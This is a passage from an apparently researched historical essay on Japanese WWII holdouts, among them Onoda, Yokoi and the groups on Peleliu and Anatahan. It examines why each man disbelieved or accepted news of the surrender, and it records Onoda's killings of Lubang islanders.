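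This shows that the news reached Onoda, which he never denied, but not that he believed it. Trefalt herself wondered about "a sense of a shared psychosis", in which a few soldiers stay together and keep up an idea that they want to believe. If she is right, his belief should have weakened once the group was gone, and the first doubts he acknowledged date from the months after Kozuka's death. But being alone on a hostile island also gave him new reasons to look for a way out, so the timing fits almost as well with his having known for years that the war was over.

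Tsuda, the memoir's ghostwriter and himself a war veteran, made a more serious charge. According to *Domitable Myth*, Hunt's article on films and books about Onoda, Tsuda came to believe that Onoda had known the war was over and had enjoyed killing. Tsuda took on the job in late March 1974 and spent three months with Onoda in the town of Ito. He later described those months in *幻想の英雄*, or "An Imaginary Hero" (津田, 1977). Some English-language articles date the book to 1976, but the catalogue of Japan's National Diet Library lists it under July 1977. Tsuda writes that he questioned Onoda about the defeat so persistently that he annoyed even himself, and that Onoda's explanations were "full of contradictions". He went on writing the memoir anyway and avoided his own doubts where it suited him.

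Tsuda had spent more time questioning Onoda than almost anyone else, and few writers would lightly admit that their own bestseller was misleading. But on this point he was still inferring from contradictions, and a man who had half believed something for decades might contradict himself when explaining it to a stranger, just as a liar would. Tsuda's son, Jun Yamada, makes a stronger claim. According to Searching for Onoda, the fundraising page for a documentary by Mia Stewart, Yamada wrote on his blog that Onoda had told him directly that he knew. If Onoda said this, it answers much of the question, though not when he first knew. But Yamada is the only witness to the remark, and Onoda was dead by the time Stewart found the blog in 2015.

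Onoda's behaviour supports his account. The fires he lit each year brought the police, and one of them led to Kozuka's death. They make more sense if he was signalling to a Japanese ship than if he knew that none was coming, although they also frightened farmers away from their rice. His letter to the ambassador also supports him. He wrote it less than two weeks after leaving the jungle, before the ghostwriter had started work, and admitted that he had been nearly certain the war was over before Taniguchi came. If he had been protecting a simple story of ignorance, he would have done better to leave that out.

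One reason to doubt Onoda is that his motive to go on disbelieving grew stronger every year. Akatsu had suggested in 1959 that his old companions were hiding from punishment, and each new killing gave Onoda more to be punished for. The most likely account seems to be that he rejected the news honestly in 1945 and found his disbelief convenient by 1965, without ever deciding to lie, though nobody can say when this changed. His claim that he had no serious doubt until 1973 is harder to believe, and he is the only source for it.

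### The people on Lubang

In October 1972 the Philippine authorities said the Japanese holdouts had killed 30 islanders and wounded 100 more. These figures cover the whole group, and nobody can now say who fired each shot, but Onoda was the officer in charge throughout. Hunt reports that Onoda gave Tsuda totals ranging from 30 to more than 130. The higher number was probably a boast, since officials are unlikely to have missed a hundred deaths on an island where everybody knew their neighbours.

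Stewart, whose mother comes from Lubang, has spent more than fifteen years recording the victims' families. Her great-uncle Emilio Viaña was having lunch on his sweet-potato farm when a bullet hit him in the leg. His two sons got him into a boat, but he bled to death before they reached help. Fulloon and Hunt date the shooting to March 1951, while HistoryNet dates it to March 1961. In 1964 Pelagio Tagle was lying down to rest during the rice harvest when the attackers came. The other workers ran, and one returned to find him beheaded. Francisco Villar died of gunshot and knife wounds in front of his young grandson. Some of these stories come from relatives speaking decades later, but Stewart also has at least six death certificates based on police reports.

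The killings affected many people besides the dead. Men with leg wounds could no longer farm, and children left school to support their mothers. Women washed clothes at the river only in large groups. Some memories are less bitter. A former village councilman who guides visitors to Onoda's caves told the Inquirer that the soldiers had not been atrocious when they plundered.

None of the deaths that Stewart has documented appears in Onoda's memoir. It does describe him firing at islanders, and Hunt says that he openly admitted in it to killing civilians. But it calls such attacks guerrilla tactics and does not mention that they included hacking farmers to death. Onoda was franker with Japanese officials. In a 1974 government record that Nagai cites, he says that he killed anyone who saw him, purely in self-defence. As the islanders cleared more land, he regarded them as invading his territory.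 But he described ambushes to Tsuda, telling him that he would wait in the shade until several islanders were walking in a line, so that one bullet could kill two. In three months Tsuda never heard him describe a fight that the islanders had started.

The memoir is therefore least reliable where Onoda had the most to lose. It is useful as a record of the reasons he gave himself for rejecting a leaflet or a voice, because some of them make him look foolish and he had little cause to invent them. Its account of the killings needs checking against Filipino evidence at every point.

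On 10 March 1974, two air force officers walked on either side of Onoda on Lubang in case islanders attacked him. The next day President Ferdinand Marcos received him at the palace in Manila, praised him as a model soldier and, without an investigation, pardoned him for the crimes he had committed during and after the war. The former mayor, Augustine Aguilar, told Stewart that people were very upset at how quickly the pardon came.

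Hunt writes that Japan bribed Marcos to pardon Onoda. But according to Nagai, Japan planned to give the Philippine government a million dollars in sympathy money, Marcos declined, and the money went to a Philippine–Japanese friendship association. Marcos was seeking closer ties with Japan at the time, which may be enough to explain the pardon. The victims' families received no individual compensation.

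Japanese newspapers gave the islanders little space. When a Filipino reporter asked about the victims at the first press conference, the Japanese interpreter cut the question off. On 13 March the newspaper *Sankei* surveyed a thousand people about Onoda but did not ask about the dead. Asked what they thought of his obeying his orders for so long, 36 per cent said it was natural and admirable in a soldier, and another 28 per cent said it could not be helped if that was his mission.

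Those answers make sense only if Onoda did not know the war was over. If he knew, he had no mission and was an armed man killing farmers to take their rice and keep them quiet. People could admire him because they believed he did not know, which is why the families and Tsuda have disputed that belief so fiercely.

Onoda's belief that the war was still on excuses less than it seems to. If he had been right, he could lawfully have fought the police and soldiers who came after him, but he could not lawfully have shot an unarmed man eating lunch, which is illegal in wartime too. The plea of self-defence also fails, because a farmer who happens to see a soldier is not attacking him. For most of the victims whose names are known, Onoda's sincere belief would at best make him a war criminal instead of a murderer.

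He also had a duty to check, and it grew stronger with every person he killed. Onoda asked for near certainty because he ignored the harm to the islanders. The cautious soldier who needed to be 95 per cent sure of peace also counted only his own losses, but the group on Lubang killed roughly one islander a year. Suppose that staying on in peacetime kills a stranger as well as wasting a season, and that the soldier gives that life the same weight, 19, as his own loss. The harm of wrongly staying rises from 1 to 20, and he should come out once the probability of peace passes 19/39, or about 49 per cent.

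Because Onoda was pardoned, no court had to decide what he had known. He went back to Lubang in 1996, after his wife had arranged a $10,000 donation for scholarships at the school in Looc, the town Stewart's family comes from. The town council gave him a resolution asking him to compensate the families of seven people it said he had killed, and about fifty of the victims' relatives protested against his visit.

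## Shōichi Yokoi on Guam, 1944 to 1972

In January 1972, two years before Onoda left Lubang, two islanders on Guam caught Shōichi Yokoi, a Japanese soldier, on his way to set shrimp traps. Yokoi, a 56-year-old tailor from the countryside near Nagoya, had been hiding since the Americans retook the island in 1944. Unlike Onoda, he had no mission. The Americans landed in July 1944, the army commander on the island died on 11 August, and Yokoi's platoon broke up in September. By the time Japan surrendered, US marines had counted 18,377 dead and 1,250 prisoners from a garrison of 20,810, leaving 1,183 men unaccounted for.

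*Private Yokoi's War and Life on Guam, 1944–1972* (Hatashin, 2009) contains a translation of Yokoi's 1974 autobiography and an account of his later life. Yokoi's wife, Mihoko, wrote down his story after he rejected a draft by the publisher, and some of the wording is hers, including "enduring the unendurable", a phrase from the Emperor's surrender broadcast. His dates are approximate because he counted months by the moon and never added the extra month that a lunar calendar needs every few years. By 1972 he was six months ahead.

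### A man who looked Japanese

Around June 1945 Yokoi's group found three other Japanese living in a hut on a cliff. A few hours later the three came running to join them. They had heard rustling outside, looked out and seen a man who looked Japanese. They relaxed, and then somebody shot at them from behind. Yokoi, who heard the story second-hand, guessed that the man was a prisoner guiding an American patrol, though the man may have been another fugitive whom the patrol was following. From then on the group did not trust strangers just because they looked Japanese.

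In July a patrol machine-gunned their camp soon after breakfast. Three men died and a fourth was shot in the abdomen. One of the survivors, Nihei, was a civilian employee of the army who had worked in the village of Inarajan. He proposed that they go to people he knew there and surrender. Yokoi did not much like the idea, but he and the others agreed. After ambushing a patrol and killing four Americans, they followed Nihei through the jungle and came out in the wrong place, above an American drill ground. They then tried Agat, another village where Nihei had friends, but found a base and an airfield there and abandoned the plan.

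These men were ready to surrender while they still believed the war was on, but they refused a few weeks later when they heard over a loudspeaker that it had ended. Under Nihei's plan, they would have surrendered to islanders he knew, whereas responding to the loudspeaker meant walking up to the people who had been shooting at them.

### The newspaper and the loudspeakers

The first message was part of a Japanese-language newspaper printed on Saipan. The men picked it up in late July and assumed an aircraft had dropped it. The paper reported that the Allies had sent Japan the Potsdam Declaration, their terms for ending the war. The men wondered whether Potsdam was on the west coast of Africa. They decided the paper was enemy propaganda and ignored it.

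As Yokoi remembered it, the paper did not report that Japan had accepted the terms. A forger trying to lure soldiers out of the jungle would probably have announced a surrender, so the omission was modest evidence that the paper was genuine. Yokoi eventually came to believe it, and he writes that twenty years later this scrap of newspaper was his only reason to hope that the two sides had made peace.

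The second message came in August, possibly on the day of the surrender. The men had kept a big fire going overnight to dry cycad nuts, and at daybreak shells and machine-gun bullets came over from Pasture Hill, where the Americans had their drill ground. That afternoon a voice called from the same direction in fluent Japanese, telling them that the war had ended and that they should throw away their weapons, strip to the waist and come to the hill. The speaker said he was a true Japanese, although he was living on American rations. He said that anyone too badly wounded to walk should make smoke, and a stretcher party would fetch him. He went on for up to two hours, and the men agreed not to fall into such a sweet trap.

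If Yokoi has the date right, the men were shelled in the morning and called to come in that afternoon, which could have meant either that the war was ending or that the call was a trap. The instructions made it look more like a trap, because they required the men to disarm first and the wounded to send up smoke, when a fire had probably drawn the shelling that morning.

In 1946 the group split, and Yokoi went off with an army medic named Shichi and a young civilian employee of the navy named Nakahata. One night they heard gunfire and screams in Japanese. In the morning they found a wrecked hut, which Yokoi recognised as Nihei's because Nihei always built them tall. That same day a new voice began calling from a hilltop and repeated the same announcement for about a week.

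The speaker gave his name as Lance Corporal Yamamoto of the 38th Regiment. He read out a notice from Satō and Takeda, two staff officers of Yokoi's division, and addressed several men by name, including a warrant officer who had served for a time alongside Yokoi's platoon. He told them that Japan had lost the war, that hot coffee was ready, and that a ship would sail for Japan on a certain day.

Yokoi climbed a tree and saw an American flag flying behind the man at the microphone. He writes that he could not believe a word from such a man. But the flag was poor evidence, because the Americans had held Guam since 1944 and would have flown it over that hill whether or not the war was over.

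Yamamoto ended each announcement with a popular song that the men knew from Manchuria, where they had served before Guam. This made them more suspicious, because the army had forbidden such songs. But the song also suggested that Yamamoto had served with the division. Singing it in public showed that he no longer feared his officers, which was equally consistent with his having changed sides and with there no longer being an army to punish him.

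Yokoi concluded that Yamamoto was a deserter or a prisoner who now worked for the Americans. He was probably right, but a prisoner working for the Americans could still tell the truth, and in the summer of 1946 almost any Japanese person with a microphone on Guam would have been working for them.

Yokoi's best reason to doubt the announcements was the gunfire. American patrols were still firing machine guns blindly into the jungle, and somebody had attacked Nihei's hut the night before the announcements began. On Lubang, Onoda's group drew much of the fire by raiding farms, but the patrols on Guam hunted every Japanese they could find until 1948. Yamamoto was telling the truth about the war, but his listeners had good reason to fear that they would be killed before they reached the coffee he offered.

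Yokoi writes that if Satō and Takeda had called to the men in person, "we might have believed them". Takeda would have been a good choice, since he had held out on Guam until the Emperor told his forces to stop. But Yokoi was a lance corporal from the supply troops and may never have heard a staff officer speak, so a voice on a hilltop claiming to be Takeda would have seemed as easy to fake as a voice reading Takeda's notice. Takeda would have had to come close enough for somebody to recognise him. Yokoi partly concedes that calling might not have persuaded him, adding that even if he had stayed put, many others would have come out.

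### What became of the seven

Seven men were still together when the first loudspeaker called in August 1945, and none of them obeyed it.

| Man | Parted from Yokoi | What became of him |
|---|---|---|
| Nihei | 1946 | Went home in 1946 |
| Shimizu | 1946 | Went home in 1946 |
| Minagawa | September 1945 | Islanders found him in May 1960 |
| Unno | September 1945 | Yokoi never saw him again |
| Shichi | Lived apart from about 1960 | Died in his shelter, early 1964 |
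| Nakahata | Lived apart from about 1960 | Died in his shelter, early 1964 |
| Yokoi | | Islanders caught him in January 1972 |

Nihei's being a civilian does not explain his early return, even though the army had never drilled him to die before surrendering. Nakahata was also a civilian and died in the jungle, while Shimizu, a soldier called up at the same time as Yokoi, went home. The messages do not explain it either, since Nihei ignored the August call along with everyone else.

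Unlike the others, Nihei had already wanted to surrender, and he knew islanders he thought he could trust. Then he and Shimizu lost their hut in a raid, and the next day someone called out to them, offering coffee and a ship. They later told Yokoi that they had gone home separately, one in the summer and one in the autumn, so the raid may have separated them. Yokoi does not record whether they walked in or a patrol caught them. If they walked in, it was most likely because staying had suddenly become much harder just as somebody offered a way out.

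The men regrouped because of personal friction, not the war. In September 1945 Nihei scolded Minagawa for coming out to gather nuts without a bag, and Minagawa left with Unno, taking Nihei's cooking pan. A few months later Shichi, who got on badly with Nihei, heard that Nihei and Shimizu were planning to leave, and persuaded Yokoi to leave first. Nakahata was out digging potatoes with Nihei and Shimizu that day, but Shichi had told him to pretend he had forgotten something and turn back. If he had stayed with them, he might have been home within the year.

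When Yokoi, Shichi and Nakahata left Nihei after the quarrel, they also lost the only man who had ever proposed surrender. Onoda's group lost its doubter too, but in that case Akatsu, the doubter, was the one who left.

Minagawa teamed up with Masashi Itō, a sergeant and machine-gunner. They found leaflets announcing the end of the war but stayed in hiding together for more than another decade. Islanders caught Minagawa in May 1960, and he helped persuade Itō to give himself up two days later. Akatsu had failed to persuade his comrades on Lubang because they saw him as a deserter. Itō had no such grievance against Minagawa, who had been captured, and had little time to get used to living alone. Of the men on Guam whose stories are known in any detail, Itō is the clearest case of a holdout whom a messenger persuaded to surrender.

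### When Yokoi knew

Yokoi writes that around 1950 he still did not know Japan had been defeated. He had a theory that Japan fought a war every ten years: against China in 1894, against Russia in 1904, and in the First World War from 1914. He therefore expected the army to return to Guam in about a decade. Unlike the open-ended promise Onoda had from his general, this theory set a date, but when the decade passed, Yokoi allowed another.

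The theory also kept him from learning from the absence of Japanese aircraft. If Japan was still fighting, its planes should have flown over Guam now and then. But a man who expected a ten-year pause would also expect an empty sky, so it would not count against the theory until the ten years were up.

Yokoi also thought that patrols were still hunting him long after they had stopped. Through the 1950s, and as late as about 1971, groups of islanders came through the jungle with dogs, beating on wood and shouting "Hoi! Hoi!" He called these raids, and noticed that they began with a gunshot in the village and made a lot of noise, which he was grateful for as a warning. Many of them were probably hunts. People make this kind of noise to drive deer and pigs towards a gun, but would keep quiet if they were trying to surprise an armed soldier. The farmer who caught Yokoi was carrying a hunting gun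 because there was wild game in the area.

By about 1962 Yokoi had accepted that Japan had lost. Every aircraft he saw was American, and they no longer had propellers. They flew straight and very fast, with a terrible high-pitched noise, and nobody could have built a fleet of jets just to deceive three men in hiding. He says none of the three had wanted to believe in the defeat. When they talked about getting off the island, somebody always changed the subject.

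Around 1965, when he was already alone, Yokoi thought the two sides had probably made peace. But he still mistook a gas tank and a block of flats being built below Pasture Hill for an American airfield.

All of this conflicts with the report, repeated by Mike Dash History, that Yokoi had known since 1952 that the war was over. That date seems to come from what he told the police on Guam after his capture. In his autobiography, he describes being questioned in a crowded room, with a few words of Japanese and questions he hardly understood. He expected his captors to kill him, so he had good reason to tell Americans that he had long known they were not his enemies.

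The autobiography is not neutral either. By the time Yokoi published it, strangers had written to him accusing him of cowardice and desertion, and it was easier to call a man a deserter if he had known for twenty years that the war was over than if he had worked it out late. He calls the Saipan newspaper his only outside information, although he has already described two loudspeaker campaigns. He also does not mention the US Navy's pamphlet drop of the early 1950s, or the search that followed the discovery of Minagawa and Itō in 1960 near the river where he lived. He could have missed one of these, but it is less likely that he missed both.

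A pamphlet from the Navy's drop would fit a date of 1952 rather well. Perhaps Yokoi read one, half believed it, and only later accepted that the end of the war meant Japan's defeat, but this is a guess, and the date remains unproven. The dispute matters less than it seems to, because by his own account he kept hiding for almost ten years after he knew that Japan had lost.

### Why he stayed after that

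In about 1962, Shichi and Nakahata proposed leaving Guam, and the three men planned a bamboo raft with a hundred coconuts to drink from and enough dried food for a month. They walked for several nights to Mount Lamlam, the island's highest point, to choose a beach. From the top they saw cliffs, two new roads along the coast and not one palm tree, and they sat down and wept. The voyage would have been far more dangerous than walking to the nearest village, about a mile from Yokoi's shelter, but they considered it because it would let them reach Japan without becoming prisoners of war.

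Yokoi set the same condition when he was alone. He reasoned that if there was peace, Japanese troops would eventually come to collect their men from the front, and he could go home with them without having been captured. Onoda, by contrast, wanted an officer to cancel his orders.

Yokoi had less to fear legally than he thought. Hatashin explains that the 1941 code forbidding capture was a statement of soldiers' ethics, not a law, but conscripts tended to believe that courts martial enforced it. Most came from peasant families, and the old authorities had punished a peasant's relatives along with him. While a disgraced samurai was supposed to take his own life, a peasant expected the authorities to execute him and the neighbours to shame his family. Susumu Sawada, another soldier who hid on a Pacific island, wrote that a court martial would have stained his family's official register and made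 his relatives suffer enough to kill them.

Fear of this kind makes news of peace almost useless. The cautious soldier on Luzon lost 1 by hiding for another season in peacetime and 19 by walking out in wartime, but he lost nothing by walking out once the war was over. Suppose that Yokoi expected to lose 5 even then, through a court martial and the disgrace of his family. If p is the probability that the war is over, walking out is the better choice only when

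$$5p + 19(1-p) < p$$

which requires p to be greater than 19/15. No probability can be greater than 1, so he stays hidden even if he is certain of peace. Leaflets and loudspeakers could only raise p. He needed news that would bring down the 5.

After six seasons, though, a holdout has lost more by hiding than he would have by coming out on the first day. Hiding makes sense only while a better way home seems likely to turn up soon, and Yokoi always had one in mind: first the army's return, then a raft, then troops who would come to collect him. Shichi and Nakahata died waiting, and Yokoi found their skeletons in their shelter early in 1964, no more than two years after all three had looked for a way off the island. He could not tell what had killed them, but a typhoon had stripped the jungle of food and both men had been growing weaker.

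Yokoi believed afterwards that the right information would have saved the three men. If somebody had explained what had happened since the war, he writes, they would have begged the Americans for help, or even Japanese tourists on a bus. This may be hindsight, since he also reports them saying that day that they would rather die than surrender. But he specifically says he would have wanted to know that the officers who had taught him never to surrender had raised a white flag themselves and gone home to comfortable lives.

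In July 1945, Yokoi set off through the jungle to surrender. This contradicts Cortazzi's review, also titled *Private Yokoi's War and Life on Guam, 1944-1972*, which attributes his years in hiding to brainwashing so effective that he could not contemplate surrender. His training had given him false beliefs about what would happen to a captured man and his family, and most of what he did was fairly sensible given those beliefs.

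### Capture

On the evening of 24 January 1972, Jesus Duenas and his brother-in-law, Manuel De Gracia, saw tall grass moving without any wind and thought a child from their village was lost. Yokoi stepped out in front of them and lunged for Duenas's gun, but the two men overpowered him easily. As they walked him to the village, they told him in broken Japanese that Minagawa had gone home and become rich. Yokoi had needed for years to hear that someone he knew had been captured and come to no harm. By then he was too frightened to take it in, and he felt that he was being marched to his death.

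Duenas's family gave Yokoi rice, meat and fish, although Japanese stragglers had killed Duenas's younger brother and nephew after the war. In the hospital Yokoi thought the X-ray table was a beheading machine. When the police brought a shovel and a pickaxe to look for his shelter, he thought they were going to make him dig his own grave. Minagawa and Itō flew in from Japan to see him on the second day. He was relieved to see people he knew, but he was still afraid.

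When Yokoi returned to Japan, he accepted that the war was over but believed that the army still existed. At his first press conferences, he assumed that its information department was in the audience. Parliament and the cabinet had abolished both long before, and the criminal law he feared had lapsed in 1947. His fear of a court martial ended on 1 April, when the hospital in Tokyo moved him to an ordinary room and reduced the guards on his door to one.

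Yokoi's family had been in no danger of disgrace, because the army had registered him as dead in September 1944 and promoted him. His mother built him a tomb in 1955, but until she died three years later, she rightly refused to believe the official report.

Yokoi was partly right about disgrace, however. Nishino (2017), reviewing Yoshikuni Igarashi's *Homecomings*, notes that millions of returning soldiers faced public contempt for losing the war and surviving it. Most people were kind to Yokoi, and by late April they had sent him about 24 million yen. But some letters urged him to cut his stomach open like a samurai, and one person enclosed a razor. Yokoi said he had never thought of suicide on Guam and first considered it in the hospital in Tokyo.

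## How holdouts on Saipan, Peleliu, Anatahan and Morotai came in

Most holdouts came home much sooner than Yokoi and Onoda, some in groups of twenty or more. Groups on Saipan, Peleliu and Anatahan received news through the Americans, as the men on Lubang and Guam did, and eventually surrendered in response. Teruo Nakamura, who lived alone on Morotai, may never have received any news.

### A general comes to Saipan

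Captain Sakae Ōba commanded a medical company on Saipan when the Americans landed in June 1944. He survived the mass charge of 7 July, in which almost 4,300 Japanese died, and led more than a hundred soldiers and two hundred civilians into the hills around Mount Tapochau, from which his men raided the American camps. The marines once walked the length of the island in a line, about two metres apart, but missed Ōba's group, some of whom were clinging to ledges just above the marines' heads.

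By 27 November 1945 Ōba had 46 men left. According to Military History Now's *The Fox of Saipan* (2022), Major General Umahachi Amō then passed him an order from Imperial General Headquarters to surrender. Amō is supposed to have first drawn some of the men out of hiding by singing the anthem of the Japanese infantry. On 1 December Ōba marched his men out and handed his sword to an American lieutenant colonel. Al Sando, a US soldier quoted in Saipan History's *Japanese > Surrender* (2009), remembered about 45 men coming out after what he took to be a short negotiation. The Americans thought they had heard the holdouts drinking sake the night before.

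The headquarters that issued the order no longer existed, so the paper had no more legal force than the orders Taniguchi read to Onoda in 1974. It could also have been a forgery. A Japanese general in person was much harder to fake, and Ōba could question him. Marianas Variety's *Captain Oba of Saipan* reports that the Americans brought in Ōba's former commanding officer. This is doubtful if it means Amō, because Amō had led a mixed brigade and Ōba came to Saipan with the 18th Infantry Regiment. Ōba may have accepted the order because of Amō's rank, without having served under him.

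Many of the details come from a novel that Don Jones, a former marine, wrote with Ōba's help and published in 1982. Photographs and an army newspaper confirm Ōba's surrender, but the singing and the handover of the order are less certain. It is unclear whether Ōba had rejected earlier news of Japan's surrender or had been waiting for someone with authority to confirm it.

### An admiral and a seaman on Peleliu

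The Americans captured only 19 of the 11,000 Japanese troops on Peleliu during the battle of autumn 1944. As the battle ended, Colonel Kunio Nakagawa split his last 56 men into 17 parties, told them to keep attacking wherever they could, and killed himself. Lieutenant Ei Yamaguchi served in Nakagawa's regiment and may have received this order, which Nakagawa was no longer alive to cancel.

Yamaguchi and 33 other soldiers and sailors ended up in a cave near the shore whose entrance was about a metre high and thirty centimetres wide. They lived on what they found at night in American rubbish dumps. Archaeology's *Place of the Loyal Samurai* (2019) reports that one of them, Kiyokazu Tsuchida, later told an archaeologist they had eaten better from the dumps than during the war. By 1947 about 35 family members were living with the small American garrison. Their presence was good evidence of peace,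 because a navy was unlikely to bring families to an island where it expected to fight, but nothing shows that the men in the cave knew about them.

In March 1947 the holdouts threw grenades at a marine patrol. The marines sent out patrols, laid ambushes and took prisoner a Japanese seaman from the group, who told them that 33 men remained under Yamaguchi, that they were quarrelling, and that they were considering a last suicidal attack. The Americans moved the families to safety, called for reinforcements and flew in Rear Admiral Michio Sumikawa, who was in custody on Guam as a witness in the war crimes trials.

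According to Pacific Wrecks' *Lt. Ei Yamaguchi*, which draws on Honolulu newspapers of the time, Sumikawa then found a cave with a lantern still burning, called out, got no answer and left a letter. The holdouts wrote back that it was a hoax and that the Americans were using a Nisei, an American-born man of Japanese descent, to play a Japanese officer. They wanted to meet the admiral if he was real.

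This note is better evidence of disbelief than most surviving records of holdouts, because the men on Peleliu wrote down their reasoning while they were still hiding, whereas Onoda explained his in a memoir after he came home. Like Onoda in 1974, they also told the other side what evidence they wanted.

Sumikawa flew back on 31 March with his personal seal, photographs of himself, Japanese newspapers, copies of the surrender document and pictures of soldiers going home. The seal and the photographs of himself could not prove that he was an admiral unless somebody in the cave already knew his seal or his face. The pictures of soldiers going home were probably more useful, because they showed the men what to expect after they surrendered.

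Accounts disagree about what persuaded the men to surrender. Time's *Army & Navy* reported in 1947 that the admiral's loudspeaker broadcasts had convinced them. But Gayle writes in *Bloody Beaches*, a Marine Corps history of the battle, that nobody responded to the loudspeaker, and that the group surrendered on 21 April after the seaman went back to the cave with letters from the men's families and from former officers in the Palau islands. *Archaeology* also credits the letters. Gayle wrote long afterwards, but his version fits the dates better. The men surrendered three weeks after the admiral's second visit, which is a long delay if the loudspeaker had persuaded them, but about right if somebody had to collect letters from Japan.

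The seaman himself may have done as much to persuade the holdouts as what he carried. Onoda's group dismissed Akatsu's note because his captors could have dictated it, but the seaman could have told his comrades if the Americans had forced him to lie, since he was with them and out of American hearing. He was also taking a risk, because according to one unconfirmed newspaper report, Yamaguchi had shot a man who wanted to surrender. Yamaguchi led 26 men out to face 80 armed marines and gave up his sword, and the rest came out separately. Asked on an American television programme in the 1990s whether he had known that the war was over, Yamaguchi answered, "We couldn't believe that we had lost."

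### Food, letters and a deserter on Anatahan

The Americans never invaded Anatahan, a small island north of Saipan where about thirty Japanese sailors and one woman, Kazuko Higa, were living when the war ended. According to *Japs. Still Hold Tiny Mariana Isle*, a newspaper report of July 1950, the US Navy thought the island too unimportant to risk a landing against the machine guns around its harbour. The Navy counted 21 holdouts and had already used pamphlets and food to try to persuade them to surrender.

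Higa had given herself up the month before, after Lieutenant Commander James Johnson, the deputy civil administrator on Saipan, started delivering parcels under a white flag. According to Last Stand on Zombie Island, the parcels contained Tokyo newspapers, magazines, beer, cigarettes, and letters from relatives and Japanese officials. The men stayed for another year.

The letters from home usually credited with persuading the Anatahan holdouts to surrender probably reached them before 26 June 1951. Pacific Wrecks reports that the Navy asked the families to write, received their letters that January with a message from the governor of Kanagawa, and dropped them on the island on 26 June. The men surrendered on 30 June. But AAP-Reuters' *Diehard Japanese on Lonely Islet Surrender at Last*, sent from Tokyo on 26 June, reported that fliers had seen a surrender flag that day and dropped leaflets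 saying that a ship would come on the 30th. A Navy official on Saipan believed the men had already read some letters. Later writers may have confused those letters with the leaflets about the ship.

If Johnson's parcels included relatives' letters from the start, letters from home had also failed on Anatahan for many months. Something else must have changed by June 1951, and the most obvious candidate is the departure of Junji Inoue, a petty officer who surrendered to the crew of a Navy tug about three weeks before the others gave up. According to Time, he told the Americans that a seaman named Ichiro was holding the rest at machine-gun point. According to other press reports, he said that some of the men threatened to kill anyone who tried to leave, and that the leaders "profess to believe" the war was still on.

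The Navy dropped more letters after Inoue's surrender. A photograph caption in the University of Hawaii collection describes him aboard the tug, reading a document that urged his companions to give up. Those companions now had a comrade who had walked over to the Americans and survived. The last leaflets promised that the Navy would return the men to their families, so they addressed what the men stood to lose as well as whether the war was over.

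Inoue's account also makes it hard to say how many of the men were holdouts by conviction. A sailor who believed his mother's letter still could not surrender if a comrade would shoot him for it. He needed to know that enough of the others believed their letters too. Letters addressed to the whole group may have helped, because each man could see that the others had also heard from home. Alternatively, Ichiro may have lost his nerve or his followers. Eighteen or nineteen men came off the island, depending on the report, and it is unclear whether the letters changed their minds or made it safe to admit what they already believed.

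### Nobody wrote to Nakamura

Nakamura, whose birth name was Attun Palalin, belonged to the Amis, one of the indigenous peoples of Taiwan, then a Japanese colony. He joined the Japanese army in 1943 and reached Morotai a few months before the Americans landed there in September 1944. His unit dispersed into the forest. According to Mike Dash History, he lived alone for a time in 1946 and 1947, rejoined the other survivors in 1950, and left for good a few years later. He later hinted that he had feared they were planning to murder him.

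There is no record that any leaflet, letter or loudspeaker appeal reached him. Nine of his former companions went home from Morotai in 1956, but they thought he was dead, so nobody had a reason to look for him. A message in Japanese might not have helped much, since he reportedly knew only a little of the language.

He could have heard the news in two other ways. His companions may have found leaflets while he was with them, though if they did, they still stayed in the forest for years. Nearby villagers also said a local hunter had befriended him and sometimes brought him salt and sugar. The hunter could have told him the news, but nobody has reported that he did, and the villagers' recollections are the only evidence of the friendship.

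Nakamura's best information came from the aircraft he often saw, which flew from an Indonesian air base on the island. He took them as a sign that the war was still on and thought they were getting faster because of an arms race. On Guam, jets had helped convince Yokoi that Japan had lost, because they were all American. Nakamura's inference was weaker, since aircraft also fly from air bases in peacetime. But he had no message to weigh against it, so he can hardly count as someone who disbelieved the news. His fear of other people kept him isolated.

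Indonesian pilots had noticed signs of somebody living in the mountains, but nobody outside the base heard about them until the publicity about Onoda in 1974 reminded people of the sightings. A Japanese mission collecting the bones of the war dead then learned of them, and Tokyo asked Indonesia for help. Eleven Indonesian soldiers reached the man's clearing on 18 December after a three-day walk. They had memorised the Japanese national anthem and sang it as they came out of the trees. They also carried a photograph of a geisha in case the anthem was not enough.

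Nakamura was thin and terrified and did not resist. For several days he still expected his captors to execute him, so the anthem can hardly have convinced him that he was among friends. It was also poor proof of who was singing, since eleven foreigners had just learned it by heart. If Amō did sing to the men on Saipan, his song was no harder to copy, and they had better reason to trust the general himself.

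### The same kind of letter on Lubang

The letters that Onoda's group rejected in 1952 were not obviously less convincing than the ones on Peleliu and Anatahan. They came from the men's own families, and some included photographs. In all three places, the easiest way to dismiss the letters was to suppose that a companion had given the men's names to the enemy. The seaman from Peleliu and Inoue from Anatahan could have done so just as easily as Akatsu.

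The strength of a letter as evidence depends on how easily the reader thinks the enemy could fake it. The brother's letter in the earlier example raised the Luzon soldier's probability of peace from 5 per cent to about 84 because he thought it almost impossible to fake. A man with Onoda's training might think American intelligence could fake the same letter so easily that he was only twice as likely to receive it in peacetime as in wartime. His probability of peace would then rise from 5 per cent to just under 10.

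Onoda overestimated the enemy's skill, at least for the photographs. Akatsu could have told the Americans that Shimada had a family, but he could not have given them new pictures of it. Somebody would have had to visit the family in Japan and get its cooperation. An enemy who could do that for several soldiers' families in 1952 had very probably won the war. The photographs were therefore good evidence that Japan had lost, even if the Americans were behind them, but the men seem not to have considered this.

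Still, the letters on Lubang had less to back them up, because they fell from a plane weeks after a gun battle and no companion brought them into the camp and stayed to answer questions. Akatsu could hardly have done so, since the others regarded him as a deserter. The marines on Peleliu also had a guide who knew where the cave was. The three men on Lubang kept moving, so even a messenger they trusted would have had to find them first without getting shot.

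The difference lay partly in the evidence, but the letters sent to Onoda's group were about as good as those sent to the others, and his group mostly read them differently. The larger groups also included people who wanted to leave. The men in the cave on Peleliu disagreed among themselves, and on Anatahan it apparently took threats to keep the men together. Those who wanted to leave could use a letter from home to argue their case. By February 1952, the only man on Lubang known to have wanted to leave had been gone for more than two years.

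## Japanese immigrants in Brazil who believed Japan had won

About 230,000 Japanese immigrants and their descendants lived in Brazil during the war, most of them in farming settlements in the state of São Paulo. Unlike the soldiers on the islands, they had houses, shops and neighbours, and no patrols were hunting them. Brazilian newspapers reported Japan's surrender widely, but within weeks most of the immigrants seem to have believed that Japan had won. The believers became known as the *kachigumi*, or victory group, and those who accepted the surrender as the *makegumi*, or defeat group. By the usual count, believers killed 23 people over the next year and a half for saying that Japan had lost or for siding with people who said so.

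### News by word of mouth

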